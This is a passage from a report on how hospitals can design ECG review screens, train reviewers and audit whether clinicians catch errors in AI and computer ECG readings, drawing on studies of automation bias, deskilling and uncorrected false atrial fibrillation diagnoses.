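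Even when confidence scores are calibrated, some errors have high scores, and reviewers may check those least. It seems safer to show the score after the clinician has committed to a reading of the rhythm, and to add checks when the score is low without removing any when it is high.

### Making acceptance an active step

Some review systems keep the software's answer provisional. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes AI-HEART, a system for ambulatory recordings in which the clinician confirms, modifies or rejects each suggestion before finalizing the report. This prevents an unread draft from becoming a diagnosis by default, but a clinician can still confirm many suggestions in a row without examining any of the strips.

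Having to name the rhythm makes the clinician think more. Kraft and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people often followed wrong AI suggestions unless the interface made them stop and think. An interface can do this by asking for the user's answer first, adding a short wait, or showing the suggestion only on request. The participants were making decisions about nutrition, not reading ECGs, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Some clinicians will probably complain about a screen like this even if it reduces overreliance.

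### What clinicians ask for

The 23 British clinicians interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues mostly did not mind whether they could follow the AI's reasoning, provided its results were accurate. They liked visual marks and wanted to be able to switch the AI on when they needed it. They disagreed about whether it should name a condition or only highlight an abnormality, partly because it doesn't have the patient's history. In emergencies they wanted less information.

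Their indifference to explanations fits what Jabbour and colleagues found. Evidence also supports their preference for marks, although many physicians in the Würzburg pilot found marks distracting and hard to ignore. There is less support for leaving diagnoses out. In the pilot, accuracy was highest with a written diagnosis, and 14 of the 23 physicians preferred it, even though they felt more autonomous with the bare trace.

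Showing the AI's reading only on request can also leave errors uncaught. Clinicians will ask for it when they feel unsure, but in Brno the fellows' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Someone who confidently misreads complete heart block as a slow sinus rhythm has no reason to ask for the AI's reading. The software should therefore show it every time, after the clinician has answered.

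Preferences about timing differ between studies. Most of Kraft's sleep scorers preferred to have the AI's help from the start, although scoring was more accurate when the AI was used as a later check. The physicians in the main Würzburg experiment preferred to look first and then see the AI's diagnosis with marks, which also made them feel more competent and secure. A hospital has no reason to assume that its staff will dislike judging first.

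Even when clinicians like a display, concerns about risk can determine what they do with the result. For *Uncertainty and risk at the point of care* (2026), Keys, Marshall and colleagues interviewed 33 clinicians in primary and emergency care about ECGs that patients had recorded themselves. The clinicians weighed the risk to the patient against the risk to themselves, which often overrode their earlier considerations. A GP might refer a patient whose trace looks normal because a watch has reported AF and ignoring it feels dangerous.

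### What looking first costs

For a GP who sees one ECG a day, an extra look costs almost nothing. The cost falls on those who overread in bulk. Two physicians in *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model* took about 23 and 24 seconds per ECG. If hiding the diagnosis added a full 24 seconds, someone who overreads 150 ECGs a day would need another hour:

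150 × 24 seconds = 3,600 seconds

An added hour is probably close to the upper limit, because a careful reader already spends part of that time on the trace. If the added time really is an hour, the reader was previously signing many reports after barely looking at the traces.

If clinicians don't have time to read every ECG without the AI's diagnosis, the hospital could hide the diagnosis on a random fifth of them. Hiding only abnormal diagnoses would also save time, but clinicians would soon learn that a hidden diagnosis meant an abnormal one.

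Emergencies need a different rule. Guidelines recommend that patients with a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage or narrowing of the heart's arteries) have a 12-lead ECG recorded and interpreted within ten minutes of arrival, according to *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*. A doctor already looking at the trace can usually spare 24 seconds of that time. The greater danger is that the software detects ventricular tachycardia while the ECG sits unopened in a queue.

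The system could move that ECG to the top of the queue and alert a doctor to "read now", without naming the rhythm. The doctor would expect something serious, so their judgement would not be fully independent, but they would still have to identify the rhythm themselves. If nobody opened the ECG within a minute or two, the system could send the diagnosis as well. Nobody appears to have tested this compromise for ECGs. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment with simulated medical emergencies in which the type of AI support affected how often providers chose correctly but had no measurable effect on how quickly they decided. Withholding a recommendation may therefore reduce accuracy without saving much time, which is a reason to reveal it as soon as the doctor has answered.

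### A layout for the 12-lead overread

A hospital could arrange the screen as follows, if the vendor's product allows it:

1. The physician sees the trace, the patient's age and symptoms, and any earlier ECG. The software's diagnosis, marks and confidence score stay hidden.
2. The physician chooses a rhythm from a short list that includes "uncertain" and "other", and saves it.
3. The software's reading appears with its marks. If the two agree, the physician signs the report.
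4. If they disagree, both readings stay on the screen. The physician looks again, selects one or writes a third, and adds a few words of explanation. A doubtful case goes to a second reader.
5. The system stores the first answer, the software's reading and the final report.

Software might label a patient as having atrial fibrillation when the patient is in sinus rhythm with frequent extra beats. Before seeing this label, the physician finds P waves and enters "sinus rhythm with extra beats". The screen then shows "atrial fibrillation" and marks the irregular intervals. The physician checks the P waves again, keeps the first answer and notes the reason. On an ordinary printout, the same physician might have seen the label, noticed the irregular beats and not looked for P waves.

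The layout fails if the physician has already seen the computer's diagnosis on the paper printout or in the emergency doctor's notes. The hospital may need to switch off the diagnostic text on the ECG machines as well as on the overread screen, and then make sure bedside clinicians without much ECG training can still get help reading the ECGs.

A hurried physician may also enter "sinus rhythm" every time just to reveal the software's answer. A sign of this is that the physician enters first answers in two seconds and then changes them to match the software's. The hospital should find out whether the physician has enough time for the work, because slowing down the reveal button would only annoy people.

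Other clinicians will enter a correct answer and then abandon it. The six readers who tested the MyoECG network for heart muscle disease judged each ECG before seeing the network's output, but still changed 100 right decisions to wrong ones. Requiring clinicians to give a reason before changing their first answer might reduce such errors, but it could also discourage changes from wrong to right, which were three times as common in that test.

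Mistakes that the physician and the software share are the hardest to catch, because the screen shows no warning when the two agree. The English general practitioners missed AF in half of their readings of traces on which the software had also missed it, and this layout would have passed all of those missed cases without a second look. The only protection it can offer is to send a small share of agreed readings to another reader.

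### A layout for the ambulatory report

Nobody can look first at two weeks of recording, so the physician has to judge first on a smaller scale, one strip at a time:

| What the screen does | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Opens with the reason for monitoring, the hours of readable signal and the heart rate trend | A short run of ventricular tachycardia barely shows on a two-week trend |
| Shows the strips from moments when the patient reported symptoms | Many dangerous rhythms cause no symptoms, or the patient faints before pressing the button |
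| Shows the flagged strips without rhythm names, mixed with a few unflagged ones | The physician assumes that any strip on the screen must be abnormal |
| Asks for a rhythm, then reveals the software's label and lets the physician confirm, modify or reject it | After many false reports, the physician rejects a true one |
| Applies the physician's answer to that strip only | The physician gets tired of similar strips and asks for a button that confirms them all |

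Suppose a report contains 12 flagged strips and four unflagged ones, and the physician spends 15 seconds on each. The review takes four minutes, including one minute on the unflagged strips. A clinic with 20 reports a day would spend 20 minutes a day on strips that the software classified as normal.

Those 20 minutes make the physician less likely to assume that every strip is abnormal, but they are a poor way to search for missed arrhythmias. A 14-day recording contains 40,320 stretches of 30 seconds. If only one contains ventricular tachycardia, four random strips have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. The clinic would do better to choose the extra strips from the fastest and slowest heart rates and from irregular stretches of the trend, as the technicians in DRAI MARTINI did.

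A button that confirms a whole group of episodes at once saves the most time, but it can also cause the most harm. If the software has grouped 200 episodes as AF and the physician confirms the group after seeing one clear example, the report may list many hours of AF even if most of the other 199 episodes are sinus rhythm with extra beats. A safer version would show the longest episode, the shortest and several chosen at random, and open the full group as soon as the physician rejects one. If a quarter of the episodes were false, five random strips would include at least one false episode about three times in four.

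## Training clinicians and technicians to review AI readings

Hiding the software's diagnosis helps only if the clinician can read the trace. Reviewers also need to know how to operate the product and what mistakes it tends to make, and a course can teach one of these skills without the others. For example, a technician who operates the product expertly may not recognise complete heart block, and a physician may read ECGs well without knowing that a patch stops transmitting after a set number of events.

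### What reviewers need to learn

To teach unaided reading, a hospital can start with the American College of Cardiology's list of ECG skills for practising cardiologists. The list includes recognising artifacts and misplaced electrodes, telling first-, second- and third-degree heart block apart, distinguishing true ventricular rhythms from rhythms that only look ventricular, and identifying normal and abnormal pacemaker function. Reviewers of AI readings also need to habitually look for the evidence before they accept a label.

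Training on the product should cover what the software does and does not analyse. Reviewers need to know the cut-off for a finding, any limit on the number of events the device can send, what an "unclassified" result means, and whether correcting one strip also changes others. They should practise removing a false label and reporting a fault.

Training on the product's failures works best with real examples. These are typical:

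| What the trace shows | What the software may report | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm with extra beats | AF | P waves before the ordinary beats |
| Tremor or a moving limb | Atrial flutter or ventricular tachycardia | Normal QRS complexes continuing through the ripples; a cleaner lead |
| A pacemaker's rhythm | Atrial flutter | Pacing spikes; the patient's record, because spikes can be too small to see |
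| AF while a pacemaker drives the ventricles | A paced rhythm, with no mention of AF | The baseline between the evenly spaced QRS complexes |
| Very small QRS complexes | Asystole | Another lead and the patient's pulse |
| Complete heart block | Slow sinus rhythm | Whether each P wave keeps the same distance from the next QRS complex |

People learn to recognize these failures slowly through daily work, but a course can show them dozens in an afternoon. In the Swedish study, the program wrongly reported AF or flutter in 89 patients among 15,799 recordings, or roughly one in 180. At that rate, a doctor who reads 100 ECGs a year would see such an error about every 21 months and might never learn that the reading was false.

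The course also needs cases in which the software missed something. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it suggests that people search less carefully when the software flags nothing.

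Clinicians can form sensible rules of thumb that don't hold for every product. Physicians in Stockholm told Allgårdh and colleagues that a normal reading from their ECG program was probably right. That may be true of their program, but one tested at NewYork-Presbyterian in 2005 labelled 10% of abnormal rhythms as normal. One of the Stockholm physicians wanted to know clearly when a reader may rely on the software. A hospital could answer with a single page that names the product and version and lists the rhythms the software reads poorly.

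### What the training standards require

Standards for ECG reading mostly count supervised readings. The *ACC/AHA clinical competence statement on electrocardiography and ambulatory electrocardiography* (2001), from two American heart organisations, recommended at least 500 to learn the 12-lead ECG and 100 a year to stay proficient. GE HealthCare, which makes ECG machines, reports these figures in its article *How Can We Fix the ECG Training Gap for Medical Students*. It also says that a task force on cardiology training recommended roughly 3,000 to 3,500 readings over three years in 2015.

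*Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), which reviewed research published from 1966 to 2002, found no evidence-based minimum number of ECGs for gaining or keeping the skill. Most recommendations rested on expert consensus. Reading a set number of ECGs also doesn't guarantee much practice at catching software errors. At the Swedish rate, the software would falsely report AF or flutter in about three of 500 ECGs and about 20 of 3,500, and a trainee who reads without the software's output would see none of these errors.

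The American College of Cardiology's *COCATS4 Unified Document* (2025) reproduces the College's 2015 standard for cardiology trainees. All trainees need Level I training. Level II is additional training that lets some cardiologists perform or interpret specific tests. The College recognises Level II only where an accepted measure of competence exists, such as a qualifying examination. AI-assisted ECG reading would probably not qualify, because no such examination seems to exist for it.

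Requirements for practising cardiologists are looser. Automated readings do not appear in any of the 24 items on the American College of Cardiology's list of ECG competencies. The College suggests that cardiologists keep up their skills through accredited courses, reviews of practice or hospital data, performance assessment and guided reflection. A physician could count a review of their own misread ECGs as professional development, but nothing on the list requires it.

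Newer training standards for heart rhythm specialists have so far focused on procedures. In 2026 the American College of Cardiology, the American Heart Association and the Heart Rhythm Society revised their training statement for electrophysiologists, the cardiologists who treat arrhythmias. The College's *Key Points From the 2026 Advanced Training Statement on CCEP* (2026) reports that the minimum number of AF ablations, procedures that destroy the tissue responsible for the arrhythmia, rose from 50 to 65. According to St. Laurent's *Top Things to Know* (2026), assessors should use several sources to judge trainees' outcomes and proficiency, and not rely on volume alone. Neither summary mentions AI, but the same principle would suit AI review well, because the number of reports a person has signed is a poor measure of how many errors they caught.

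*Machine learning in cardiology education* (2026) argues that cardiologists should learn to evaluate AI systems and work with them rather than remain passive users. It is a curriculum proposal and sets no standard that an employer could check.

Some standards separate the skills needed for different recordings. The Cardiac Care Network's *Standards for the Provision of Electrocardiography (ECG)-Based Diagnostic Testing in Ontario* (2017) has separate provisions for physicians who read ambulatory recordings, laboratory staff who handle them, and the review of interpretations. A hospital could add AI review to a framework like this instead of building a new one.

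Cardiovascular Credentialing International, a private certification body, offers technicians in the United States an examination in rhythm analysis. Such a credential can satisfy Medicare's rule for independent testing facilities. It is evidence that a technician can recognise arrhythmias, but a technician who passes may still accept the software's labels without question when there are hundreds to check before the end of a shift.

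No cardiology society or certification body appears to set a number of training hours or a test for AI-assisted ECG reading. The EU's AI literacy duty doesn't set either of these, so each hospital has to decide what its reviewers must be able to do.

### What hospitals and manufacturers provide

Hospitals publish very little about how they prepare staff for ECG AI tools. No named hospital or health system appears to have published both a description of its training and results showing whether reviewers caught more errors afterwards. Some may have good programmes that they have never written up. Without test results, though, a hospital's statement that it trains its reviewers is unverified, and usually means that they attended a session.

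Manufacturers supply instructions for use and often a demonstration, but both can leave out the information a reviewer most needs. The Zio AT's labelling, for example, omitted the transmission limit. General teaching material from manufacturers, such as GE HealthCare's article, may help people learn to read an ECG, but it can't replace examples of a particular product's mistakes.

A hospital can ask the vendor for error counts by rhythm and for anonymised recordings that the current version of the AI misread, each with the correct diagnosis. It should add errors from its own archive, because the vendor chooses which examples to supply. If the vendor claims that its user training reduces errors, the hospital should ask how many wrong readings the trained users corrected and who ran the test.

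### How much ECG courses help

Doctors have plenty of room to improve. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information*, cite a 2020 review of 78 studies in which accuracy ranged from 4% to 95%, with a median of 54%. Solano (2026), writing in the British Cardiovascular Society's *From Tracings to Thinking*, gives medians by level of training:

| Readers | Median accuracy |
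|---|---|
| Medical students | 42.0% |
| Resident doctors | 55.8% |
| Physicians outside cardiology | 68.5% |
| Cardiologists | 74.9% |

Accuracy rises with training, but the table doesn't show how much of the rise is due to courses. Cardiologists chose to specialise in the heart and have read thousands of ECGs at work, and the studies behind each figure used different tests.

Short courses can teach basic rhythm recognition quickly. In a study described by GE HealthCare, students received online teaching with feedback on every case. The researchers calculated that students would need an average of 112 minutes and 34 practice cases to score 75% on a rhythm-strip examination. A busy department can make time for that, at about three minutes per case. But students who score 75% still get a quarter of the strips wrong, and the researchers acknowledged that the 12-lead ECG is harder and may take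 more practice.

Solano attributes lasting weaknesses in ECG reading to training that relies on exposure. In his view, an effective course continues over time and gives trainees protected hours, explicit feedback and the chance to hear experts reason aloud. This is expert commentary rather than a trial comparing courses. His point about feedback also applies to software errors, because a reviewer who never finds out that a reading was false learns nothing from having seen it.

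Courses are also harder to evaluate than they look, as an experiment by Guo and colleagues shows. At a hospital in Tianjin, 19 doctors read 50 difficult ECGs without any clinical information. Two weeks later they read the same ECGs alongside diagnoses, test results and drugs that an AI had selected from each patient's record. Average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 36.2% but did not clearly improve for life-threatening conditions.

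The cardiologists changed an average of 7.2 right answers to wrong ones and the trainees changed 4.0, which the researchers found surprising. But the cardiologists started with about 23 right answers, compared with about 12 for the trainees, so both groups lost about a third of their right answers. Both also gained more right answers than they lost.

No group reread the ECGs without the extra information, so some of these changes probably came from chance or practice. Chance and practice would also affect the results if a hospital tested its staff before and after a course. The hospital could train half of its reviewers first, test everyone at the same time to compare the two groups, and then train the rest.

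It is much less clear how long the gains from training last. A test score at the end of an afternoon's training is weak evidence of how well someone will review AI readings on a night shift six months later, so a hospital needs to retest its reviewers.

Training cases should include patient histories, some of them misleading. Guo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which a correct history improved accuracy and a misleading one reduced it, especially among junior doctors. A reviewer who sees "known AF" in the notes may accept a false AF reading more readily.

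### Physicians trained in AI literacy

General AI courses teach how AI systems work and why users should question their answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians who had taken such a course still followed bad AI advice.

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with conventional references and advice from ChatGPT-4o available. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, they inserted errors into the advice for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the assignments scored the answers.

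| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The true difference in reasoning score could plausibly be from 8.3 to 19.7 points. The drop was probably larger in cases with flawed advice, because half of the cases in the second group had sound advice. If scores on the cases with sound advice were unaffected, scores on the others fell by about 28 points.

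Participants were free to ignore the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Some of the British clinicians interviewed about ECGs preferred AI to be optional, but making it optional did not prevent the harm here.

The trial had no untrained group, so it can't prove that AI literacy courses are ineffective. As Sánchez points out, it shows only that the course did not prevent the effect. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

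The result applies only partly to ECGs. Checking a language model's fluent reasons for a diagnosis can take as much work as solving the case, whereas an ECG reviewer can compare a short label with the trace. But the physicians in the trial had more than 12 minutes per case, while a physician overreading ECGs may spend less than half a minute. The trial also had a far higher share of flawed cases than routine ECG work, which might have made the physicians more suspicious than usual. The trial is good evidence that a general course is not enough by itself, but its 14-point figure does not estimate the harm on ECGs.

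A general course may also address the wrong problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. If people defer to advice from any source, teaching them about neural networks won't help much, and reviewers should practise checking the trace whether the reading came from software, a technician or a senior colleague.

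Warnings at the moment of decision may help physicians beyond what training does. In a second trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging those of three language models from different families. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, this group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone. The true benefit could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9.

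Because the physicians saw both kinds of warning, the trial can't show which one helped. An ECG version might run a second, independently developed program and alert the reviewer when the two disagree. It would probably help least with traces that both programs misread, such as sinus rhythm with many extra beats. Nobody appears to have tested it with ECG reviewers.

### Whether AI weakens unaided skill

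Reviewers may lose what they learned in training faster if the software does most of the reading. This loss of unaided skill after long use of automated help is called deskilling. It affects patients even if the software is always available, because reviewers need that skill to notice when the software is wrong.

The main evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel during colonoscopy. They looked at colonoscopies done without AI and compared the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

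Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of six percentage points could plausibly be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5, and it persisted when the researchers adjusted for other differences between the examinations.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in patients or seasons could explain part of the fall. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports that some experts also object that the doctors did more procedures in the later period and may have been tired.

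A third figure in eWeek's account supports the critics. With the AI on, the doctors' detection rate was 25.3%, lower than before the AI was introduced. In a randomized trial that Sánchez cites, similar AI raised detection from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the Polish AI also helped, something else may have lowered detection in the later months, both with and without AI. Deskilling could still be part of the cause, since doctors who had become less watchful might also find less with the AI on. These explanations can't be separated using the published figures, and three months is too short to show whether a loss would last.

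No study appears to have measured how well the same clinicians read ECGs unaided before and after they began using a neural network. The Stockholm physicians whom Allgårdh and colleagues interviewed used an older program. Allgårdh and colleagues recommend that hospitals pay attention to deskilling when they introduce AI, but interviews can't establish whether deskilling occurs.

A study of ECG reading would also have trouble establishing a baseline, because printed computer diagnoses have been common for decades. Experienced doctors may already have lost some skill by relying on older programs, and younger ones may never have learned to read an ECG without a printed diagnosis. A hospital that studied the effect of adding a neural network today would be measuring a further change in people who already had help from a computer.

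Better software could make the problem worse, because reviewers who see fewer errors get less practice at catching them and have more reason to expect the label to be right. Deskilling could also have contributed to the falling share of edited reports at Cedars-Sinai. A hospital can find out whether its reviewers are losing skill only by testing them repeatedly without the software's reading.

### A programme a hospital could run

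The following programme is a proposal. No trial has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are starting points.

| Step | Content | Time per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 ECGs with no software reading | 40 minutes |
| Product session | Limits, settings, correcting labels, reporting faults | 1 hour |
| Failure practice | About 35 cases, mostly software errors, with feedback after each | 2 hours |
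| Test | 160 ECGs with software readings, of which 40 are wrong | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Retest every six months | 40 new ECGs with no software reading | 40 minutes |

The first four steps take each reviewer six hours and 20 minutes, or about 127 hours in total for a department with 20 reviewers. The hospital has to measure the baseline before the software goes live, because it can't reconstruct one later.

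During failure practice, reviewers write down the rhythm and the evidence for it before they see the correct answer. A cardiologist then explains which feature of the trace identifies the rhythm. Someone who has mistaken extra beats for atrial fibrillation (AF) should see several more traces with extra beats in the same session, mixed with real AF so that "extra beats" doesn't become the automatic answer.

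The test includes 40 deliberately wrong readings, and a reasonable initial pass mark is 80%, or 32 of them corrected. Because chance still affects who passes, the next table shows how likely a reviewer is to reach 80% on tests with 20 and 40 errors, depending on the share of such errors the reviewer would catch in the long run.

| Errors caught in the long run | Chance of passing with 20 errors | Chance of passing with 40 errors |
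|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 24% | 11% |
| 80% | 63% | 59% |
| 90% | 96% | 98% |

The longer test is more likely to fail a reviewer who catches only 70%. Neither test is reliable for reviewers close to the pass mark. A reviewer who fails should therefore get more practice and a new set of ECGs while a second reader checks their reports.

An 80% pass mark may also be too strict. The cardiology fellows in Brno accepted 31% of the wrong diagnoses, so they caught 69% at best. A reviewer at that level would pass the longer test only about one time in ten. The hospital should try the test on its most experienced cardiologists first. If several fail, the hospital can check whether the ECGs are unreasonably hard or the answers are disputed before lowering the mark.

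Reviewers should also have to leave at least 114 of the 120 correct readings (95%) clinically unchanged, so that nobody passes by rejecting everything. Dangerous errors need a separate rule, because a reviewer could correct 39 of the 40 errors and still accept a reading of "sinus rhythm" on a tracing that shows complete heart block. That reviewer should go through the case with a cardiologist.

Technicians who scan long recordings need a different test, such as several two-hour excerpts in which the software's list of findings omits some runs of ventricular tachycardia. Staff who watch telemetry should practise checking another lead and calling the nurse within a time limit.

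Between tests, each reviewer should receive a short monthly file of their mistakes. For each mistake, it should show the trace, the reviewer's answer, the expert's answer and the feature of the trace that determines the correct answer. The correct answer must come from an expert, because feedback based on the software's reading would teach reviewers to agree with the software. If half of a reviewer's mistakes involve paced rhythms, their next practice set should contain more of those rhythms.

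Unaided practice need not take extra time, because reviewers get some from every ECG on which the screen hides the software's diagnosis at first.

The six-monthly results are most useful when combined across the whole group of reviewers. A hospital needs roughly 770 readings on each occasion to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unaided accuracy from 80% to 74%, about the size of the fall in the Polish study. Twenty reviewers who read 40 ECGs each provide 800. The two sets of ECGs must be equally difficult. The hospital can arrange this by dividing a pool of ECGs at random and giving each set first to half of the reviewers. A small clinic would have to pool its results with others.

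When the vendor updates the software, the hospital should collect examples of the new version's errors and have reviewers practice again with those. The new version may handle extra beats well but misread paced rhythms, and reviewers who learned the old version's weaknesses would be looking for errors the software no longer makes.

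## Auditing whether wrong readings are corrected in routine care

A reviewer who passes a test can still approve a wrong reading at the end of a long shift. To find out how often this happens, a hospital has to reread ECGs from routine care and compare the true rhythm with the software's reading and the signed report. Several research teams have done this for AF. Their results seem to conflict because the teams counted different things.

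### What happened after false AF readings

Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients on which a computer program had reported atrial fibrillation. The program was wrong on 442 ECGs from 382 patients. In 92 of those patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the error.

As a result, 39 patients received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. In 43 patients, the false reading led to a final diagnosis of paroxysmal AF, the kind that comes and goes. Later normal ECGs would give doctors little reason to remove that diagnosis, because people with paroxysmal AF have normal ECGs between episodes.

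Lindow and colleagues found a higher rate of uncorrected errors in Swedish primary care. Of the errors with a physician's interpretation on file, 47% went uncorrected. The rate falls to 40% (36 of 89) if the 12 errors without an interpretation are counted as corrected.

The Swedish doctors corrected a smaller share of the errors, but false readings led to wrong treatment about as often in both studies. Twelve of the 89 Swedish patients (13%) started anticoagulants, and 39 of the 382 patients in Bogun's study (10%) received some inappropriate treatment. The comparison is rough because the two teams counted different drugs. An audit that checks only the signed report would miss wrong treatment, so the hospital should also check what each patient received.

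Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, report a much lower rate, with 17 of 217 wrong readings (7.8%) left uncorrected. However, the 217 include 119 ECGs on which the software missed AF as well as 98 on which it falsely reported it. The researchers also counted an error as corrected if a repeat ECG produced the right computer reading, so the 7.8% does not depend on physicians' corrections alone.

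Lindow and colleagues give a correction rate of 85% for the same study. The two figures would be consistent if about 15 of the 17 uncorrected errors were false AF readings, since 15 is about 15% of 98.

### When physicians overread an older program

Another study allows a fuller count because it includes the errors that physicians introduced. Smith, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *A deep neural network for 12-lead electrocardiogram interpretation outperforms a conventional algorithm*, compared Veritas, a conventional program whose readings physicians had overread in routine care, with Cardiologs, a neural network, on 24,123 consecutive ECGs. At least one program reported AF on 858 of the ECGs, and experts diagnosed a random 500 of these.

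Veritas was right on 80.2% of the 500, and the physicians who overread it were right on 90.0%. On the ECGs that Veritas had misread, the physicians were right only 62% of the time. The number of errors in each group follows from these percentages:

- Veritas wrong: 500 × 19.8% = 99
- Errors the physicians left uncorrected: 99 × 38% = about 38
- Physicians wrong in total: 500 × 10% = 50
- Errors the physicians introduced: 50 − 38 = 12

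The physicians therefore corrected about 61 errors and introduced about 12. Review helped, but they left more than a third of the software's errors uncorrected.

Cardiologs was right on 91.2% of the 500 ECGs, about the same as Veritas and the physicians together. It was right on 90% of the ECGs that Veritas had misread, but this figure overstates its advantage over Veritas, because any program with different weaknesses would do better than Veritas on those ECGs. The result does suggest that an audit could use a second program to find ECGs on which the two programs disagree, so that experts can reread them.

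In one study, even fully trained cardiologists were less accurate when they had an automated reading, because they did not correct its errors. Smith and colleagues cite the study in a passage from their paper that is reprinted in *Atrial fibrillation?* on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog. A hospital should therefore not assume that a cardiologist's overread will catch whatever the bedside doctor missed.

### Why the rates differ

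| Study | Wrong readings | Left uncorrected | Who could correct them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | 382 patients with false AF | 92 (24%) | Ordering physicians in a hospital |
| Lindow and colleagues | 89 patients with false AF or flutter | 36 (40%, or 47% of those with an interpretation on file) | Primary care physicians |
| Bae and colleagues | 217 ECGs with false or missed AF | 17 (7.8%) | Ordering physicians in a hospital, or a repeat ECG |
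| Smith and colleagues | 99 ECGs with false or missed AF | About 38 (38%) | Overreading physicians |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the first two rows. The plausible range is 20% to 29% for Bogun's 24%, and 36% to 58% for Lindow's 47%. Lindow and colleagues point to the setting, since primary care doctors need to know something about every part of medicine and can't all be expected to be expert ECG readers. Only 3% of the patients with false readings had come in with palpitations, while about half had come for a routine visit, so many of the doctors may not have been thinking about arrhythmias.

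The software's error rate also depends on where people use it. *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, from a Japanese task force, notes that reported rates of wrong readings differ between health-check centres, general hospitals, university hospitals and heart hospitals. A hospital therefore can't combine the software's error rate from one study with the reviewers' correction rate from another and expect the result to describe its own patients.

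The error rate also depends heavily on whether an audit counts patients or ECGs. In Bogun's study, the software was wrong on 19% of the ECGs but in 35% of the patients. A patient with permanent AF may have many correctly labelled ECGs in the archive, which lower the error rate per ECG. Lindow and colleagues avoided this by using only each patient's first ECG read as AF or flutter.

Later articles sometimes misquote these figures. Lindow and colleagues describe Bogun's 382 patients as 382 ECGs, and write that misdiagnosis changed the treatment of 42% of the patients. The 39 patients who received inappropriate treatment were 42% of the 92 whose wrong readings were not corrected, and 10% of all 382.

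Dr. Smith's ECG Blog reprints a passage from the Veritas study that contains a similar error. The passage describes the physicians' 38 wrong readings as "62% of Veritas® misdiagnoses", but 38 of 99 is 38%, and 62% is the share the physicians got right. It also swaps Bae's rates for false and missed AF. Anyone who sets a target from published rates should take them from the original abstracts and check what the denominator includes.

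### The override rate at Cedars-Sinai

Most hospitals could calculate an override rate, the share of automated reports that the reviewer changes, without rereading any ECGs. At Cedars-Sinai, either better software or weaker checking could have caused the long fall in this rate. But figures from the years in between, also published by Chiu and colleagues, help rule out one simple explanation:

| Period | Reports changed | Share read by version 22 of the software |
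|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 42.2% | Almost none |
| 2013–14 | 30.9% | 44% |
| 2015–16 | 47.6% | 88% |
| 2017–18 | 39.4% | 72% |
| 2019–20 | 21.7% | 65% |
| 2021–22 | 25.6% | 49% |
| 2023 | 18.4% | 2% |

The override rate rose and fell several times. It more than halved between 2015–16 and 2019–20, although version 22 read most of the ECGs in both periods. The other versions can't account for the drop, because even if physicians had changed every report from those versions in 2015–16 and none in 2019–20, the override rate for version 22 would still have fallen from at least 41% to at most 33%.

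Something besides the software version must therefore have changed. Reviewers may have checked less carefully, different physicians may have taken over the work, or the hospital may have stopped rewording reports that were already correct. Chiu and colleagues could not adjust for staff turnover or changes in local practice, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

The rate at which physicians altered reports also does not identify the best readers. It did not rise steadily with experience, and the researchers had excluded physicians with extremely high rates, such as those who altered more than 95% of their reports. Because any change in the text counted, such a physician might be very careful or just prefer different wording.

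Counting deleted diagnoses is more informative than counting edited reports, but the percentages also depend on which reports are included. In the reports they edited, physicians deleted 28.3% of the abnormal rhythm labels and 58.2% of the pacemaker labels. Unedited reports kept all their labels, so the share deleted across all reports must be lower.

A hospital can make its override rate more useful by having reviewers choose the rhythm from a list instead of typing it. The system can then count a change from "atrial fibrillation" to "sinus rhythm" separately from a punctuation edit. If reviewers suddenly changed the rhythm less often, that would be a good reason to reread some ECGs, though it would not show whether the software or the checking had changed. The system should also store the software version number with each reading. Cedars-Sinai had four versions in use in 2019–20, so comparing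 readings from before and after a given date would have mixed them.
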